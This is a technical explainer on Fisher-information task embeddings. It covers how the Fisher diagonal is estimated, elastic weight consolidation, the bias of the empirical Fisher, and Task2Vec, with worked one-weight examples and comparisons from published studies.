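# Fisher-information embeddings for measuring which weights different tasks share

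## What the Fisher information of a task measures

A Fisher-information embedding is a list of numbers that summarises how strongly a neural network's output on one task responds to small changes in the network's weights. Researchers compute a list for each of several tasks in the same network and compare them. Two tasks overlap when the same weights have high values in both lists. People have used this overlap to choose which task to train on first, to guess which old skills new training will damage, and to argue that two tasks use the same part of a network. The last use is much harder to defend than the others. The name comes from the statistician Ronald Fisher, whose measure of information describes how much a set of observations reveals about an unknown parameter. Here the parameters are the network's weights.

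### Weights, loss and gradient

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A network that classifies takes an input x, such as a photograph, and returns a probability p(y | x) for each possible output y. These probabilities depend on the weights.

The loss measures how bad the model's current output is. For a classifier, it is usually minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct label, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. The gradient of the loss lists, for each weight, the rate at which the loss changes as that weight increases. Training repeatedly computes the gradient and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

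*Exploring and Predicting Transferability across NLP Tasks* (Vu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) defines a task as a dataset paired with an objective function (also called the loss). One set of clothing photographs can therefore supply many tasks, such as sorting the pictures by colour or by type of garment.

### The Fisher information matrix

Take a network with n weights and feed it an input x. Draw an output y at random from the network's own probabilities, and compute g, the gradient of log p(y | x) with respect to the weights. Multiply every entry of g by every entry of g, which fills an n-by-n table (the outer product g gᵀ). Then average the table over the task's inputs and over the outputs drawn for each input:

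F = E over x, E over y drawn from p(y | x), of g gᵀ

This average is the Fisher information matrix F. The outputs in it come from the model, and using the dataset's labels instead gives a different quantity, the empirical Fisher. Choosing between the two is part of deciding how to estimate F.

The matrix is useful because it predicts how far the network's output will move. Suppose each weight changes a little, and write dw for the list of changes. A standard measure of the gap between the old output probabilities and the new ones is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the average, over outputs drawn from the first distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, and it is zero when the distributions agree. Martens (2014), in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, gives the approximation for small changes:

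KL ≈ ½ dw·F·dw

The formula comes from expanding the divergence in powers of dw, and its error is of third order. The first-order term is the average of g under the model's own probabilities, which is zero because probabilities sum to one. The second-order term contains the average second derivative of log p. That derivative has two parts. One averages to zero for the same reason, and the other is −g gᵀ. Kunstner, Hennig and Balles (2019) concede in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* that this equality between a product of first derivatives and a second derivative may look counterintuitive. It holds only because the average is taken over the model's own outputs.

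KL divergence is not symmetric in general, but up to second order the formula is the same in either direction.

*TASK2VEC* (Achille, Maji and colleagues, 2019), which popularized task embeddings of this kind, omits the factor of one half from the expansion. This doesn't affect comparisons between tasks, because it rescales every entry of every matrix by the same amount. But if the formula is used to calculate the actual change in the output, the result is twice as large as it should be.

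Papers often call F the sensitivity of the loss, which is slightly imprecise. The curvature of the loss is an average over the dataset's labels, while F is the same average over labels drawn from the model's predictions. The two agree when the model's probabilities match the data, but they can differ a good deal when the network fits its task badly.

### One weight and a logistic output

The simplest network that shows what makes F large or small has a single weight w and a yes-or-no output. For an input x, the probability of "yes" is given by the logistic function p = 1/(1 + e^(−wx)). If y is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", the gradient of the log-probability of y with respect to w is (y − p)x.

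"Yes" comes up with probability p and contributes a squared gradient of (1 − p)²x². "No" comes up with probability 1 − p and contributes p²x². Weighting the two and adding them leaves p(1 − p)x², so

F = the mean of p(1 − p)x² over the task's inputs

Achille and colleagues derive the same expression in matrix form for a classifier with many features. The expression has two factors, x² and p(1 − p). The first is large when the weight multiplies a large input and zero when the input is zero, because the weight then has no effect on the output. The second peaks at 0.25 when p = 0.5 and falls towards zero as the network grows confident in either direction. An input at p = 0.98 contributes about a thirteenth of what it would at p = 0.5. The Fisher information of a task therefore comes mostly from inputs the network is uncertain about.

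With w = 0 and x = 1, F is 0.25, so the KL formula gives a divergence of ½ × 0.25 × 0.2² = 0.0050 when w increases by 0.2. The exact divergence is 0.00499.

The formula for F does not include the correct labels, so flipping every label in a dataset leaves F unchanged if the weight is fixed. Labels affect F only through training, which sets the weight. Training on the flipped labels changes w to −w and p to 1 − p, so p(1 − p) stays the same. A high Fisher value does not show that a weight has learned anything, because training on pure noise labels pushes w towards zero, where p = ½ for every input and F is the largest those inputs permit.

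### Keeping only the diagonal

The Fisher matrix of a model with n weights has n² entries. For a small model with a million weights, that is a trillion entries, which take up four terabytes at four bytes each. BERT-Base, the 2018 language model that Vu and colleagues used, has 110 million weights, so its full matrix would have about 12 quadrillion entries.

Almost everyone therefore keeps the diagonal alone, which has one non-negative number per weight:

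Fᵢ = E over x, E over y drawn from p(y | x), of (∂ log p(y | x) / ∂wᵢ)²

Storing the diagonal takes four megabytes for the million-weight model. When only one weight changes, the diagonal gives the same approximation as the full matrix, KL ≈ ½ Fᵢ dwᵢ². When many weights change together, the diagonal adds up their separate effects and ignores the off-diagonal entries, which record whether two changes reinforce or cancel each other. Achille and colleagues acknowledge that dropping these entries amounts to assuming that such correlations do not matter.

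The best-known use of the diagonal is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, introduced at DeepMind. A network that learns task A and then trains on task B usually loses much of its skill at A. EWC adds a penalty to the loss on B:

penalty = (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (wᵢ − aᵢ)²

Here aᵢ is the value of weight i at the end of training on A, Fᵢ is its Fisher value on A, and λ sets how much the old task counts against the new one. Apart from λ, the penalty is the diagonal approximation above, which estimates how far the network's outputs on task A have drifted. It holds weights with high Fisher values close to their old values and leaves the others nearly free to move. Van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, notes that a large proportion of studies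 in the field still use EWC as a baseline, and likewise justifies the diagonal as a measure of how much the output would change if each weight changed slightly.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues also checked whether the Fisher diagonal ranks weights sensibly by importance. They trained an agent on an Atari game, added random noise to its weights, and measured the score. Noise concentrated on the low-Fisher weights lowered the score less than noise spread evenly, which supports the ranking. They then added only noise that, according to the Fisher estimate, should not change the output at all, but the score fell about as much as it had with noise concentrated on the low-Fisher weights. They concluded that the method is overconfident about which weights are unimportant, so a low Fisher value is weaker evidence that a weight is unimportant than a high value is that a weight is important.

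### From Fisher kernels to task signatures

Using these gradients as descriptions rather than as a training signal predates deep learning. In *Exploiting generative models in discriminative classifiers* (1999), Jaakkola and Haussler took a probability model of the data and used the gradient of each example's log-probability as that example's features. They called the resulting similarity score the Fisher kernel and tried it on DNA fragments and protein sequences. Each gradient described a single example, not a task.

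Kirkpatrick and colleagues used Fisher information to compare whole tasks. Alongside EWC, they proposed a score from 0 to 1 for how much the Fisher matrices of two tasks overlap, and they used it to test whether a network that had learned two tasks kept them in separate weights. Three years later, Task2Vec represented each task as a vector derived from the diagonal of its Fisher matrix. It passes every dataset through the same fixed pretrained network so that the vectors are comparable, and Achille and colleagues computed them for 1,460 image-classification tasks. Vu and colleagues applied the method to 33 language tasks in 2020.

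Researchers are still developing these methods. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) builds Task2Vec-style embeddings from the squared gradients that an optimiser already accumulates during training. *The Geometry of Updates* (Sweeney, 2026) compares the Fisher matrices of a language model's output layer without building them. It uses a 16-kilobyte signature per task, for models with a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens.

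### Sensitivity and mechanism

Everything so far concerns sensitivity, meaning how much a network's output or loss changes when a weight changes slightly. Many readers of an overlap score want to know about the mechanism, the computation by which the network solves the task. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use "mechanism" to mean the organisation of activations and transformations that together produce a behaviour. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), an explanation at this level should identify what algorithm the network follows and where in the network that algorithm sits. Researchers identify a mechanism by altering a component, or removing it (an ablation), and seeing which abilities break.

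The one-weight network, with inputs +1 and −1, shows how much the effect of a small change to the weight can differ from the effect of deleting it.

| Weight w | Probability of "yes" at x = 1 | Fisher value F | KL change when w rises by 0.2 | KL change when w is set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.0050 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.105 | 0.0020 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.018 | 0.0003 | 0.60 |

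The last column runs in the opposite order to the Fisher column. At w = 4, deleting the weight reduces a confident classifier to random guessing, yet the weight's Fisher value is the lowest of the three. At w = 0, the weight does nothing and its Fisher value is the highest. This is consistent with the KL formula, which describes only small changes, whereas setting 4 to 0 is a large one. Real networks have many weights and will rarely reverse the order so exactly, but the confidence that makes a network good at a task also lowers its Fisher values on that task.

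Much of the literature moves from sensitivity to use without comment. Vu and colleagues write that the Fisher captures the loss's sensitivity to small perturbations of the parameters, and that this "intuitively tells us" which parameters are most useful for the task. Kirkpatrick and colleagues read a small overlap as showing that two tasks depend on different sets of weights, and a large one as showing that both use the same weights. The inference has some basis, since a weight that the output ignores completely has a Fisher value of zero, and a weight with a high value does affect the output. But two tasks can be sensitive to the same weight while the network uses it quite differently for each, and the overlap score alone cannot distinguish that case from a shared computation.

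A high Fisher overlap may show that two tasks share a mechanism, or only that both losses are sensitive to the same weights. Recent work gives reason to ask the same question about importance scores in general. *Parameter Importance-Driven Continual Learning for Foundation Models* (2025) measured the overlap between different tasks' important parameters in several language and vision-language models, and found that it correlated only weakly with how much the models forgot. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) found a positive correlation between the overlap in two tasks' important components and the damage that training on one did to the other. The paper does not treat this as proof, and proposes freezing the shared components, training only the rest on the first task, and checking whether performance on the second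 task partly recovers.

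## Estimating the Fisher diagonal for a task

Computing an overlap score requires estimating two Fisher diagonals. The definition averages over inputs and over the model's own outputs. Researchers approximate these two averages in at least five ways, and often don't say which they used. Task2Vec has a further method, based on adding noise to the weights. Van de Ven points out that Kirkpatrick and colleagues never spelled out their computation or released official code. Several different implementations now circulate online. In the formulas below, gᵢ(x, y) is the derivative of log p(y | x) with respect to weight i.

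### Summing over every class

For a classifier, the average over outputs is a finite sum, so a computer can work it out in full:

exact: Fᵢ ≈ mean over x of Σ over y of p(y | x) · gᵢ(x, y)²

This estimate is unbiased, and its only error comes from the choice of inputs. Averaging over a few hundred inputs instead of the whole dataset saves time. The estimate requires one gradient per class for every input, which is little computation for two classes but a lot for a thousand.

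Computing the Fisher diagonal exactly is infeasible for a language model. The model predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so every position in a passage is a classification over the whole vocabulary, with one gradient needed for each possible token. With the 128,256-token vocabulary in Sweeney's study, a 500-token passage would need about 64 million gradients.

*Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* gives a shortcut for classifiers, a closed form for the Fisher that combines the derivatives of the raw class scores using the predicted probabilities. Each derivative is needed only once per input, but there is still one for every class, and in 2019 the standard software libraries supported such derivatives poorly.

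### Sampling a label from the model

The cheap unbiased alternative is to draw one label per input from the network's own probabilities:

sampled: Fᵢ ≈ mean over x of gᵢ(x, ŷ)², with ŷ drawn at random from p(y | x)

This takes one gradient per input however many classes there are, but the estimate is noisy. In the one-weight network with x = 1 and p = 0.98, the Fisher value is 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0196. A sampled label is "yes" 98% of the time, giving a squared gradient of 0.0004, and "no" 2% of the time, giving 0.9604. These average to the correct value, but almost all of it comes from the rare "no" labels. With 500 such inputs the typical error is about 31% of the true value, and reducing it to 10% takes about 4,700 inputs. The exact sum has no error here because every input is the same.

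Soen and Sun (2024) worked out this variance for each weight in *Trade-Offs of Diagonal Fisher Information Matrix Estimators*. For a given input, the variance is inversely proportional to the number of sampled labels, but it also depends on how strongly each weight affects the network's outputs, so the same number of samples can give a good estimate for one group of weights and a poor one for another. They also studied a version that averages the negative second derivative of log p instead of the squared first derivative. It was generally less noisy in their toy regression and classification problems, but it takes more compute, can return negative values, and is not guaranteed to be unbiased for networks built from ReLU units, which output zero whenever their input is negative.

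Some code replaces the random draw with the network's most likely label, which removes the sampling noise but biases the estimate. In the example above, the estimate is always 0.0004, which is 49 times too small. For a squared-error loss, it is always zero, as Kunstner and colleagues note.

The equivalent for a language model is to keep the passage fixed as context and sample one token from the model at each position. Wiest (2026), in *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, did this at every answer position of a series of language tasks. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning for language models, instead samples a whole response to each prompt. The two methods estimate slightly different quantities, because the first measures sensitivity along the dataset's text and the second along text the model generates.

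### Using the dataset's label

The empirical Fisher also takes one gradient per input, but with the label that came with the data:

empirical: Fᵢ ≈ mean over pairs (x, y) in the dataset of gᵢ(x, y)²

Kunstner and colleagues argue that the empirical Fisher, which uses the training labels, is not a sampled estimate of the Fisher information. Training labels aren't drawn from the model's distribution, so averaging over more of them doesn't bring the estimate closer to the Fisher information.

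For the earlier input with p = 0.98, the empirical value is 0.0004 if the label is "yes", which is 49 times too small, and 0.9604 if the label is "no", which is 49 times too large. These errors average out only if 98% of such inputs are labeled "yes", meaning the network's confidence matches how often it is right.

Defenders of the empirical Fisher say that it roughly matches the true Fisher by the end of successful training. Kunstner and colleagues reply that the two matrices converge only if the model can represent the true distribution of labels and there is enough data relative to the model's capacity. Good accuracy doesn't guarantee either condition. They fitted logistic regressions to 1,000 points from two clusters. When the clusters had the shape that logistic regression assumes, the two matrices agreed, although the classifier was only 73% accurate. With other cluster shapes, accuracy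 was at least 85% but the empirical Fisher was a poor approximation of the true one.

Large networks fail the data condition because they can fit their training examples almost perfectly. For a squared-error loss, the empirical Fisher multiplies each example's contribution by its squared error, so it goes to zero as the errors shrink. The true Fisher has no such factor and stays the same. For classification, both shrink. When the probability of the correct class is 1 − ε, the true Fisher falls like ε and the empirical Fisher like ε². *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (2026) describes the same effect in the output layer, where the importance scores of all the classes' weights vanish once the model is confidently correct.

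*World Model for Battery Degradation Prediction Under Non-Stationary Aging* (2026) reports that, after convergence, its EWC penalty was about a ten-thousandth of the data loss and had no effect. The study fixed this by measuring importance at epoch 10 of each training phase, before the gradients became too small. The paper attributes the problem to the Fisher information, but its formula squares gradients of the data loss. If that loss is a squared error, as is usual for forecasting a continuous quantity, the true Fisher would not have vanished.

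The bias also changes how much each example counts. Suppose 100 inputs all have p = 0.98 and one of them has the wrong label. That example contributes 96% of the empirical total. Wiest derives the general form of this weighting and finds that corrupted, high-loss examples dominate the matrix. Dividing each example's contribution by the squared size of its loss gradient at the output removes the weighting. This change alone raised accuracy over ordinary EWC by 2.00 percentage points on the image benchmark ImageNet-R (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 3.07).

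For a language model, the dataset's label is the next token in the text. A pretrained model run on ordinary prose probably comes closer to meeting the two conditions, since it can't memorise most of that text. A model fine-tuned to near-zero loss on a few thousand answers clearly doesn't meet them, and such models are common in studies of forgetting.

### Squaring a whole mini-batch

PyTorch, a widely used deep-learning library, normally returns one gradient for a whole mini-batch, the group of examples that pass through the network together. The squaring in the Fisher diagonal has to happen separately for each example, so a straightforward implementation must run batches of one. Many people square the batch gradient instead:

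batched: Fᵢ ≈ mean over batches of (mean over the batch of gᵢ(x, y))²

Squaring the summed gradient of a batch can make a weight look irrelevant even when every example is sensitive to it. If a batch holds two examples whose gradients for a weight are +1 and −1, the mean of the squares is 1, but the square of the sum is 0. According to van de Ven, the continual-learning libraries Avalanche and PyCIL both compute the Fisher from the squared sum, which probably makes it the most common method in that field.

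How bad the error is depends on the average gradient over the dataset. Benzing (2020), in *Unifying Regularisation Methods for Continual Learning*, derived the expected value for random batches of size b. Write ḡ for the average gradient and E for the empirical Fisher value of the weight:

expected batched value = ((b − 1)/b) · ḡ² + (1/b) · E

Squaring the average gradient of a batch, instead of each example's gradient, gives an expected value of E/b + (1 − 1/b)ḡ², where b is the batch size, E is the weight's empirical Fisher value and ḡ is its average gradient over the task's data. At the end of training ḡ is close to zero, so this is roughly the empirical Fisher divided by b, and a comparison that ignores scale is barely affected. Away from a minimum, the ḡ² term can be larger than E/b. Suppose the batch size is 128 and two weights have gradients with a standard deviation of 1 and averages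 of 0 and 0.1. Their empirical Fisher values are 1.00 and 1.01, but their batched values are 0.0078 and 0.0178, which makes the second weight look more than twice as important. This matters for task signatures because a fixed probe network usually hasn't trained on the tasks it describes, so its average gradient need not be close to zero.

Squaring the mean batch gradient and multiplying by the batch size, as *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* does, is a sound shortcut if the labels are sampled from the model. Each example's gradient then averages to zero, so the cross-terms between examples cancel over repeated draws. For example, if a batch has two examples and each gradient is independently +1 or −1 with equal odds, the sum is equally likely to be +2, 0, 0 or −2. Its square averages 2, and dividing by the two examples gives the correct value of 1.

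If language model code runs one passage at a time and squares its gradient, it combines the gradients from hundreds of token predictions before squaring. This brings back the error above when the target tokens come from the dataset, but only adds noise when they are sampled from the model.

### Reusing the optimiser's running average

Adam, the standard optimiser for neural networks, already stores a squared-gradient average for every weight:

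v ← α·v + (1 − α)·(batch gradient)²

*Fishers for Free?* asks whether v can stand in for the Fisher diagonal without extra computation. v uses dataset labels rather than labels sampled from the model, and it squares the gradient of a whole batch rather than of each example. It also averages over past steps, when the weights had other values. With the usual α of 0.999, gradients more than 1,000 steps old receive about 37% of the total weighting. (The paper puts this memory at about 10,000 steps, which would need α = 0.9999.) The scale of v also differs from the Fisher's by a factor that depends on the batch.

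Computing the Fisher for the paper's task-embedding experiment, which covered 22 language datasets, took 51,900 seconds (more than 14 hours), including 8,300 for HotpotQA alone. Loading Adam's average instead took less than a tenth of a second.

Across six settings the average did about as well as the Fisher, and both beat methods that used neither.

| Setting | Fisher | Adam's average | Baseline without Fisher |
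|---|---|---|---|
| Merging eight language models | 53.6 | 58.0 | 48.5 |
| Merging by gradient matching | 93.99 | 94.00 | 93.88 |
| Pruning 75% of an image network | 64.8 | 63.9 | 58.8 |
| Choosing which weights to fine-tune | 82.4 | 82.3 | 73.2 |
| EWC on Split CIFAR-100 | 75.96 | 75.30 | 61.82 |

The figures are average scores in per cent. In the sixth setting, which used task embeddings to predict transfer, Adam's average was also competitive. "Fisher" in this paper means the empirical Fisher, so both estimators use the dataset's labels. The ranking also depends on the training schedule. When the researchers merged each model's best checkpoint instead of its last, the score for the Fisher rose to 59.0 and the score for Adam's average fell to 55.1. Scale matters when the values are used in a penalty. On Split CIFAR-100, EWC with the unscaled average reached 61.53%, no better than training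 without EWC.

For a language model, the optimiser's running average of squared gradients is the only estimate of the Fisher diagonal that needs no extra computation, provided the optimiser's state still exists. Developers rarely publish that state. The method also doesn't suit a fixed probe network, because the average only builds up while the weights are changing.

### How much the choice matters for elastic weight consolidation

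Van de Ven compared the estimators directly. He split MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) into five tasks of two classes each, and trained a network on the tasks one after another with a separate output layer per task. The MNIST network had two hidden layers of 400 units, and the CIFAR-10 network was a reduced ResNet-18. He tested each estimator over a wide range of penalty strengths with 30 random seeds, and scored it by the final network's test accuracy averaged over all five tasks. The table gives the best result for each estimator, with standard errors.

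| Estimator | Split MNIST (%) | Split CIFAR-10 (%) | Training time, CIFAR-10 (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, all training examples | 99.12 ± 0.16 | 84.91 ± 0.65 | 972 |
| Exact, 500 examples | 98.93 ± 0.15 | 84.57 ± 0.72 | 668 |
| Sampled label | 99.12 ± 0.12 | 83.77 ± 0.72 | 817 |
| Dataset label | 99.12 ± 0.12 | 83.28 ± 0.77 | 817 |
| Squared batches of 128 | 99.11 ± 0.16 | 83.38 ± 0.66 | 667 |
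| No EWC | 85.41 ± 0.88 | 69.53 ± 1.34 | 627 |

The estimators tie on Split MNIST. On Split CIFAR-10, van de Ven calls the advantage of the exact computation substantial, which seems a little strong because it beats the empirical Fisher by 1.63 points, about 1.6 standard errors if the runs are independent. Any of the estimators gains roughly 14 points over no EWC, while the choice between them changes the result by one or two.

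Computing the Fisher diagonal exactly on 500 examples added 41 seconds to training, compared with 40 for the batched shortcut and 190 for sampling a label for every example. Its accuracy was within half a point of the best. But each task had only two classes, so the exact sum needed only two gradients per image, and the time savings don't carry over to a large vocabulary.

The estimators differed much more in the penalty strength λ they needed. On Split MNIST, the best λ for the batched version was orders of magnitude larger than for the exact version. Benzing's formula accounts for much of this difference if the code averages the loss over each batch, as most code does. The batched values are then about 128 times too small, so λ has to be larger to compensate.

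### What these comparisons leave untested

Both studies score an estimator by downstream results, mostly accuracy after EWC, and Benzing's main result shows that this is a coarse measure. Two rivals to EWC define a weight's importance quite differently. Synaptic Intelligence uses the weight's share of the fall in loss during training, while Memory Aware Synapses uses how strongly the size of the output responds to the weight. Benzing showed that both approximate the square root of the Fisher diagonal. For Memory Aware Synapses, the correlation with that square root was about 0.9 on one image benchmark and nearly 1 on another.

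Synaptic Intelligence's importance estimates resemble the Fisher diagonal because of an unintended bias. The method uses the same mini-batch to compute the weight update and to estimate the gradient, which adds a term made of squared gradient noise. This bias was five to six times larger than the quantity the method was designed to measure. Removing it lowered accuracy on a split CIFAR benchmark from 74.4% to 72.5%, and keeping only the bias gave 75.1%.

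Taking the square root of the Fisher values greatly changes how their total is spread over the weights. If two weights have Fisher values of 1 and 100, the larger holds 99% of the total before the square root and 91% after. Yet EWC reached 73.1% with the Fisher and 73.5% with its square root. Good EWC results therefore can't establish that an estimator gives the right overlap score, which depends on that spread.

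EWC also tolerates errors in scale, because retuning λ absorbs them. It uses one task's Fisher diagonal at a time, whereas an overlap score compares two diagonals whose errors may differ. If a network has nearly memorised task A and fits task B loosely, the empirical Fisher for A will come mostly from a few badly fitted examples and the one for B from a broad mix. Independent sampling errors make two diagonals look less alike than they are, so estimates from too few samples can make related tasks seem separate. None of these studies computed the overlap of the same pair of tasks with several estimators. The task-embedding experiment in *Fishers for Free?* comes closest, but it did not include the true Fisher.

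### Choosing an estimator

For a classifier with few classes, the exact sum over a few hundred examples is the best default. Van de Ven also recommends using fewer examples before making other approximations when computing time is short. For many classes, or for a language model, the better default is to sample one label per prediction from the model. This estimates the true Fisher, which Kunstner and colleagues recommend in virtually all cases, and takes no more compute than the empirical Fisher. The empirical Fisher is defensible for reproducing an earlier result, ideally reported with the network's loss on each task so that readers can judge the bias. Squaring batch gradients computed from dataset labels is hard to justify in a network that hasn't trained on the task. Adam's running average of squared gradients is good enough for a first screening of many fine-tuned models.

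No single number of examples suits every case. Benzing used 500 or 1,000 images, and *Fishers for Free?* describes a few hundred to a few thousand as typical. The variance is inversely proportional to the number of examples, so halving the error takes four times as many. In the confident one-weight network above, 500 sampled labels can leave an error of 31% in a single entry. To check whether there are enough examples, one can split each task's examples in half, estimate the Fisher from each half, and compute the overlap between the two estimates. If that overlap is 0.8, an overlap of 0.75 between two different tasks is nearly as high as the data allow. Using the same number of examples for every task avoids making tasks with fewer examples look more distinct than they are.

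Van de Ven asks authors to describe how they computed the Fisher, and warns against copying a penalty strength from a paper whose implementation might differ. Anyone reporting an overlap score should state where the labels came from, how many examples were used, whether gradients were squared before or after averaging over tokens and over examples, which checkpoint was used, and each task's score against itself.

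## Turning the Fisher diagonal into a task embedding with Task2Vec

For ResNet-34, a standard image-recognition network, the Fisher diagonal is a list of about 21 million numbers. Task2Vec shortens it to roughly 8,000 and makes each entry refer to the same part of the same network for every task. Achille and colleagues built Task2Vec for images and used convolutional networks, in which each layer is a set of filters. A filter is a small block of weights that slides across the picture and responds wherever a particular pattern appears.

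### The recipe

1. Take a probe network. Theirs was a ResNet-34 that had already learned to classify ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs.
2. Replace its final layer, the classifier, with a new one that has an output for each of the task's classes. Train only that layer on the task and leave the other layers, the feature extractor, as they were.
3. Run the task's images through the network and estimate the Fisher diagonal for the feature extractor. Leave out the classifier's own weights, because their number changes with the number of classes.
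4. Average the Fisher values within each filter, and join the averages into one vector.

The labels enter at step 2. Two tasks with the same images use the same feature extractor, so their embeddings can differ only because their classifiers differ. The gradient for a filter's weights passes back through the classifier, so the filter gets a high value when the classifier relies on the features the filter detects.

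### Why every task needs the same network

Achille and colleagues note that Fisher matrices from different networks are not directly comparable. One reason is that their entries don't correspond. Even two networks with the same architecture may learn the same feature in different positions if they are trained from different random starts. Swapping two filters in a layer, along with their outgoing connections, leaves the network's output unchanged but swaps two entries of the embedding.

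The raw Fisher values also depend on an arbitrary choice of scale, not just on the task. In a network of ReLU units, doubling every weight that leads into a unit and halving every weight that leads out of it leaves the output unchanged. But the Fisher values of the incoming weights fall to a quarter, and those of the outgoing weights rise fourfold.

When all tasks share a probe network, each embedding entry refers to the same filter in every task. Each filter also has the same scale across tasks, but some filters still have much larger values than others in every task. The Task2Vec distance therefore divides each entry by the sum of the two tasks' values for that filter before comparing them.

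### Reading the Fisher values off the noise a network tolerates

A Fisher value describes the network at a single setting of its weights. Achille and colleagues worried that the loss of a deep network is too irregular for one setting to be representative, and that the estimate is too noisy when a task has few examples. They instead add Gaussian noise to the weights and measure how much each weight tolerates. A weight that tolerates a lot of noise has a low Fisher value.

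If the loss were the only consideration, the best amount of noise would usually be none. The objective therefore has a second term, which pulls the noise towards a fixed reference amount called the prior:

L(Λ) = average loss with noisy weights + β · KL(noise with precision Λ ‖ noise with precision λ²)

Precision is one divided by the variance, so high precision means little noise. The constant β sets how strongly the prior pulls.

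For a single weight, write s = 1/Λ for the variance of the noise. The noise is symmetric, so the slope of the loss averages out, and to second order the loss rises by ½Hs, where H is the second derivative of the loss with respect to that weight. The KL term contributes (β/2)(λ²s − log s), plus a constant. Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives

Λ = H/β + λ²

and therefore H = β(Λ − λ²). The appendix by Achille and colleagues has 2H/β in place of H/β, but the extra factor of two does not follow from their objective. It makes little difference to comparisons between tasks, since it rescales every curvature term equally.

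The one-weight logistic network with inputs +1 and −1 illustrates the estimator, with β = 0.01 and λ² = 1. At w = 2 the Fisher value is 0.105, so the best precision is 11.5 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.29. At w = 4 the network is more confident and tolerates about twice as much noise, because the Fisher value is 0.018, which gives a precision of 2.8 and a standard deviation of 0.60.

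If all the weights in a filter share one precision, the same algebra gives the average of H over the filter, so the estimator already does the averaging in step 4.

When the loss is flat, H is zero and every precision equals λ². Achille and colleagues call this the trivial embedding. Too little data has a similar effect. Without the stray factor, their main formula is Λ = NF/β + λ², where the number of examples, N, multiplies the Fisher term but not the prior. With F = 0.105 and β = λ² = 1, ten examples give a precision of about 2, close to the trivial value of 1, and a thousand give 106. A task with very few examples therefore gets a nearly trivial embedding instead of an erratic one.

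H is the curvature of the loss on the dataset's labels, which equals the Fisher only under certain conditions. Achille and colleagues justify the substitution by saying that the two coincide at local minima. But a probe's feature extractor has never trained on the task, so there is no particular reason to expect it to be at a minimum, and the noise method may estimate something slightly different from the Fisher.

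Achille and colleagues trained the new classifier for two epochs and then trained it jointly with the precisions, using a learning rate 100 times higher for the precisions. They also trained a separate λ² for each layer. Each epoch used 10,000 images regardless of dataset size, sampled evenly across classes, so the embedding describes a class-balanced version of the task. The whole study, including fine-tuning 156 feature extractors and training 4,100 classifiers, took about 1,300 GPU hours.

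### What a two-layer network shows about the embedding

For a small network, the Fisher values of the feature extractor have an exact formula. Let the network compute features z_k = σ(U_k · x) from the input x, where σ is the logistic function, and then a probability p = σ(w · z). The weights U are the feature extractor and the weights w are the classifier. The Fisher value of the weight from input j to feature k is

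F_kj = mean over x of p(1 − p) · [w_k z_k(1 − z_k)]² · x_j²

This is the one-weight formula with an extra middle factor, which is large when the classifier relies on feature k and the feature's value does not stay near 0 or 1.

As in the one-weight network, swapping the label names doesn't change the embedding, and inputs near the decision boundary contribute most to it. The number of entries in the embedding doesn't depend on the number of classes, because the embedding doesn't include the classifier's weights.

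According to Achille and colleagues, the magnitude of the embedding grows with the difficulty of the task, since a confident classifier makes p(1 − p) small. On real tasks, they found that the sum of the entries correlated with the test error. The formula only partly supports this, because it also contains the square of the classifier weight w_k. For one feature with z = ½ and x = 1, classifier weights of 0, 2, 4, 8 and 16 give Fisher values of 0, 0.049, 0.105, 0.071 and 0.005. The Fisher value is therefore small both when the network finds the task easy and when the features don't help at all.

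In the extreme case, random labels push the classifier weights towards zero, and the Fisher values of the feature extractor go to zero with them. A small Task2Vec embedding can therefore come from either a very easy task or one that can't be learned. In the one-weight network, which has no separate classifier, random labels instead pushed the Fisher value to its maximum.

The norm also grows with the size of the dataset. *Supplementary material for TASK2VEC* plots it for five tasks, from about a hundred examples to over ten thousand, and it rises across the range. The paper attributes this growth to learning from more examples being a more complex task. But the N in the estimator would produce some growth by itself, and the plot can't separate the two effects, so comparing the norms of tasks with very different amounts of data is risky.

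### Tasks that share the same images

Two tasks could have different embeddings simply because their images differ. An embedding of the inputs alone is a useful control for this. Achille and colleagues built one, which they call a domain embedding, by averaging the probe's feature activations over a task's images without using the labels.

On iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs divided into species-classification tasks, the domain embedding and Task2Vec produced similar clusters. This is unsurprising, because pictures of rodents look very different from pictures of orchids. Good clusters on these tasks are therefore weak evidence that Task2Vec captures anything about a task beyond its pictures.

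The clothing tasks are a better test. The iMaterialist dataset supplied 228 yes-or-no tasks about attributes such as colour, material and style, all on the same kind of fashion photograph. The domain embedding put them all in one cluster with no visible structure, while Task2Vec spread them out and grouped related attributes. For instance, recognising jeans landed near recognising denim and ripped clothing, although the three are different types of attribute (garment, material and style).

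Achille and colleagues tested Task2Vec on 64 toy tasks that all used the same inputs, a uniform grid of points over a square. Each task divided the points into two categories in a different way. They embedded each task with two simple probes, one using ten random ReLU features and the other using cubic polynomials. With both probes, the embeddings grouped similar-looking tasks and separated tasks with complicated boundaries from tasks with simple ones.

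The supplement adds a third case, Taskonomy, a set of tasks on shared images that includes edge detection, depth estimation and object recognition. Grouping the tasks by Task2Vec distance took about five GPU hours and separated them into two-dimensional, three-dimensional and semantic groups, much as Taskonomy's own transfer experiments had done. This worked even for depth estimation, which is quite unlike the classification the probe was trained on.

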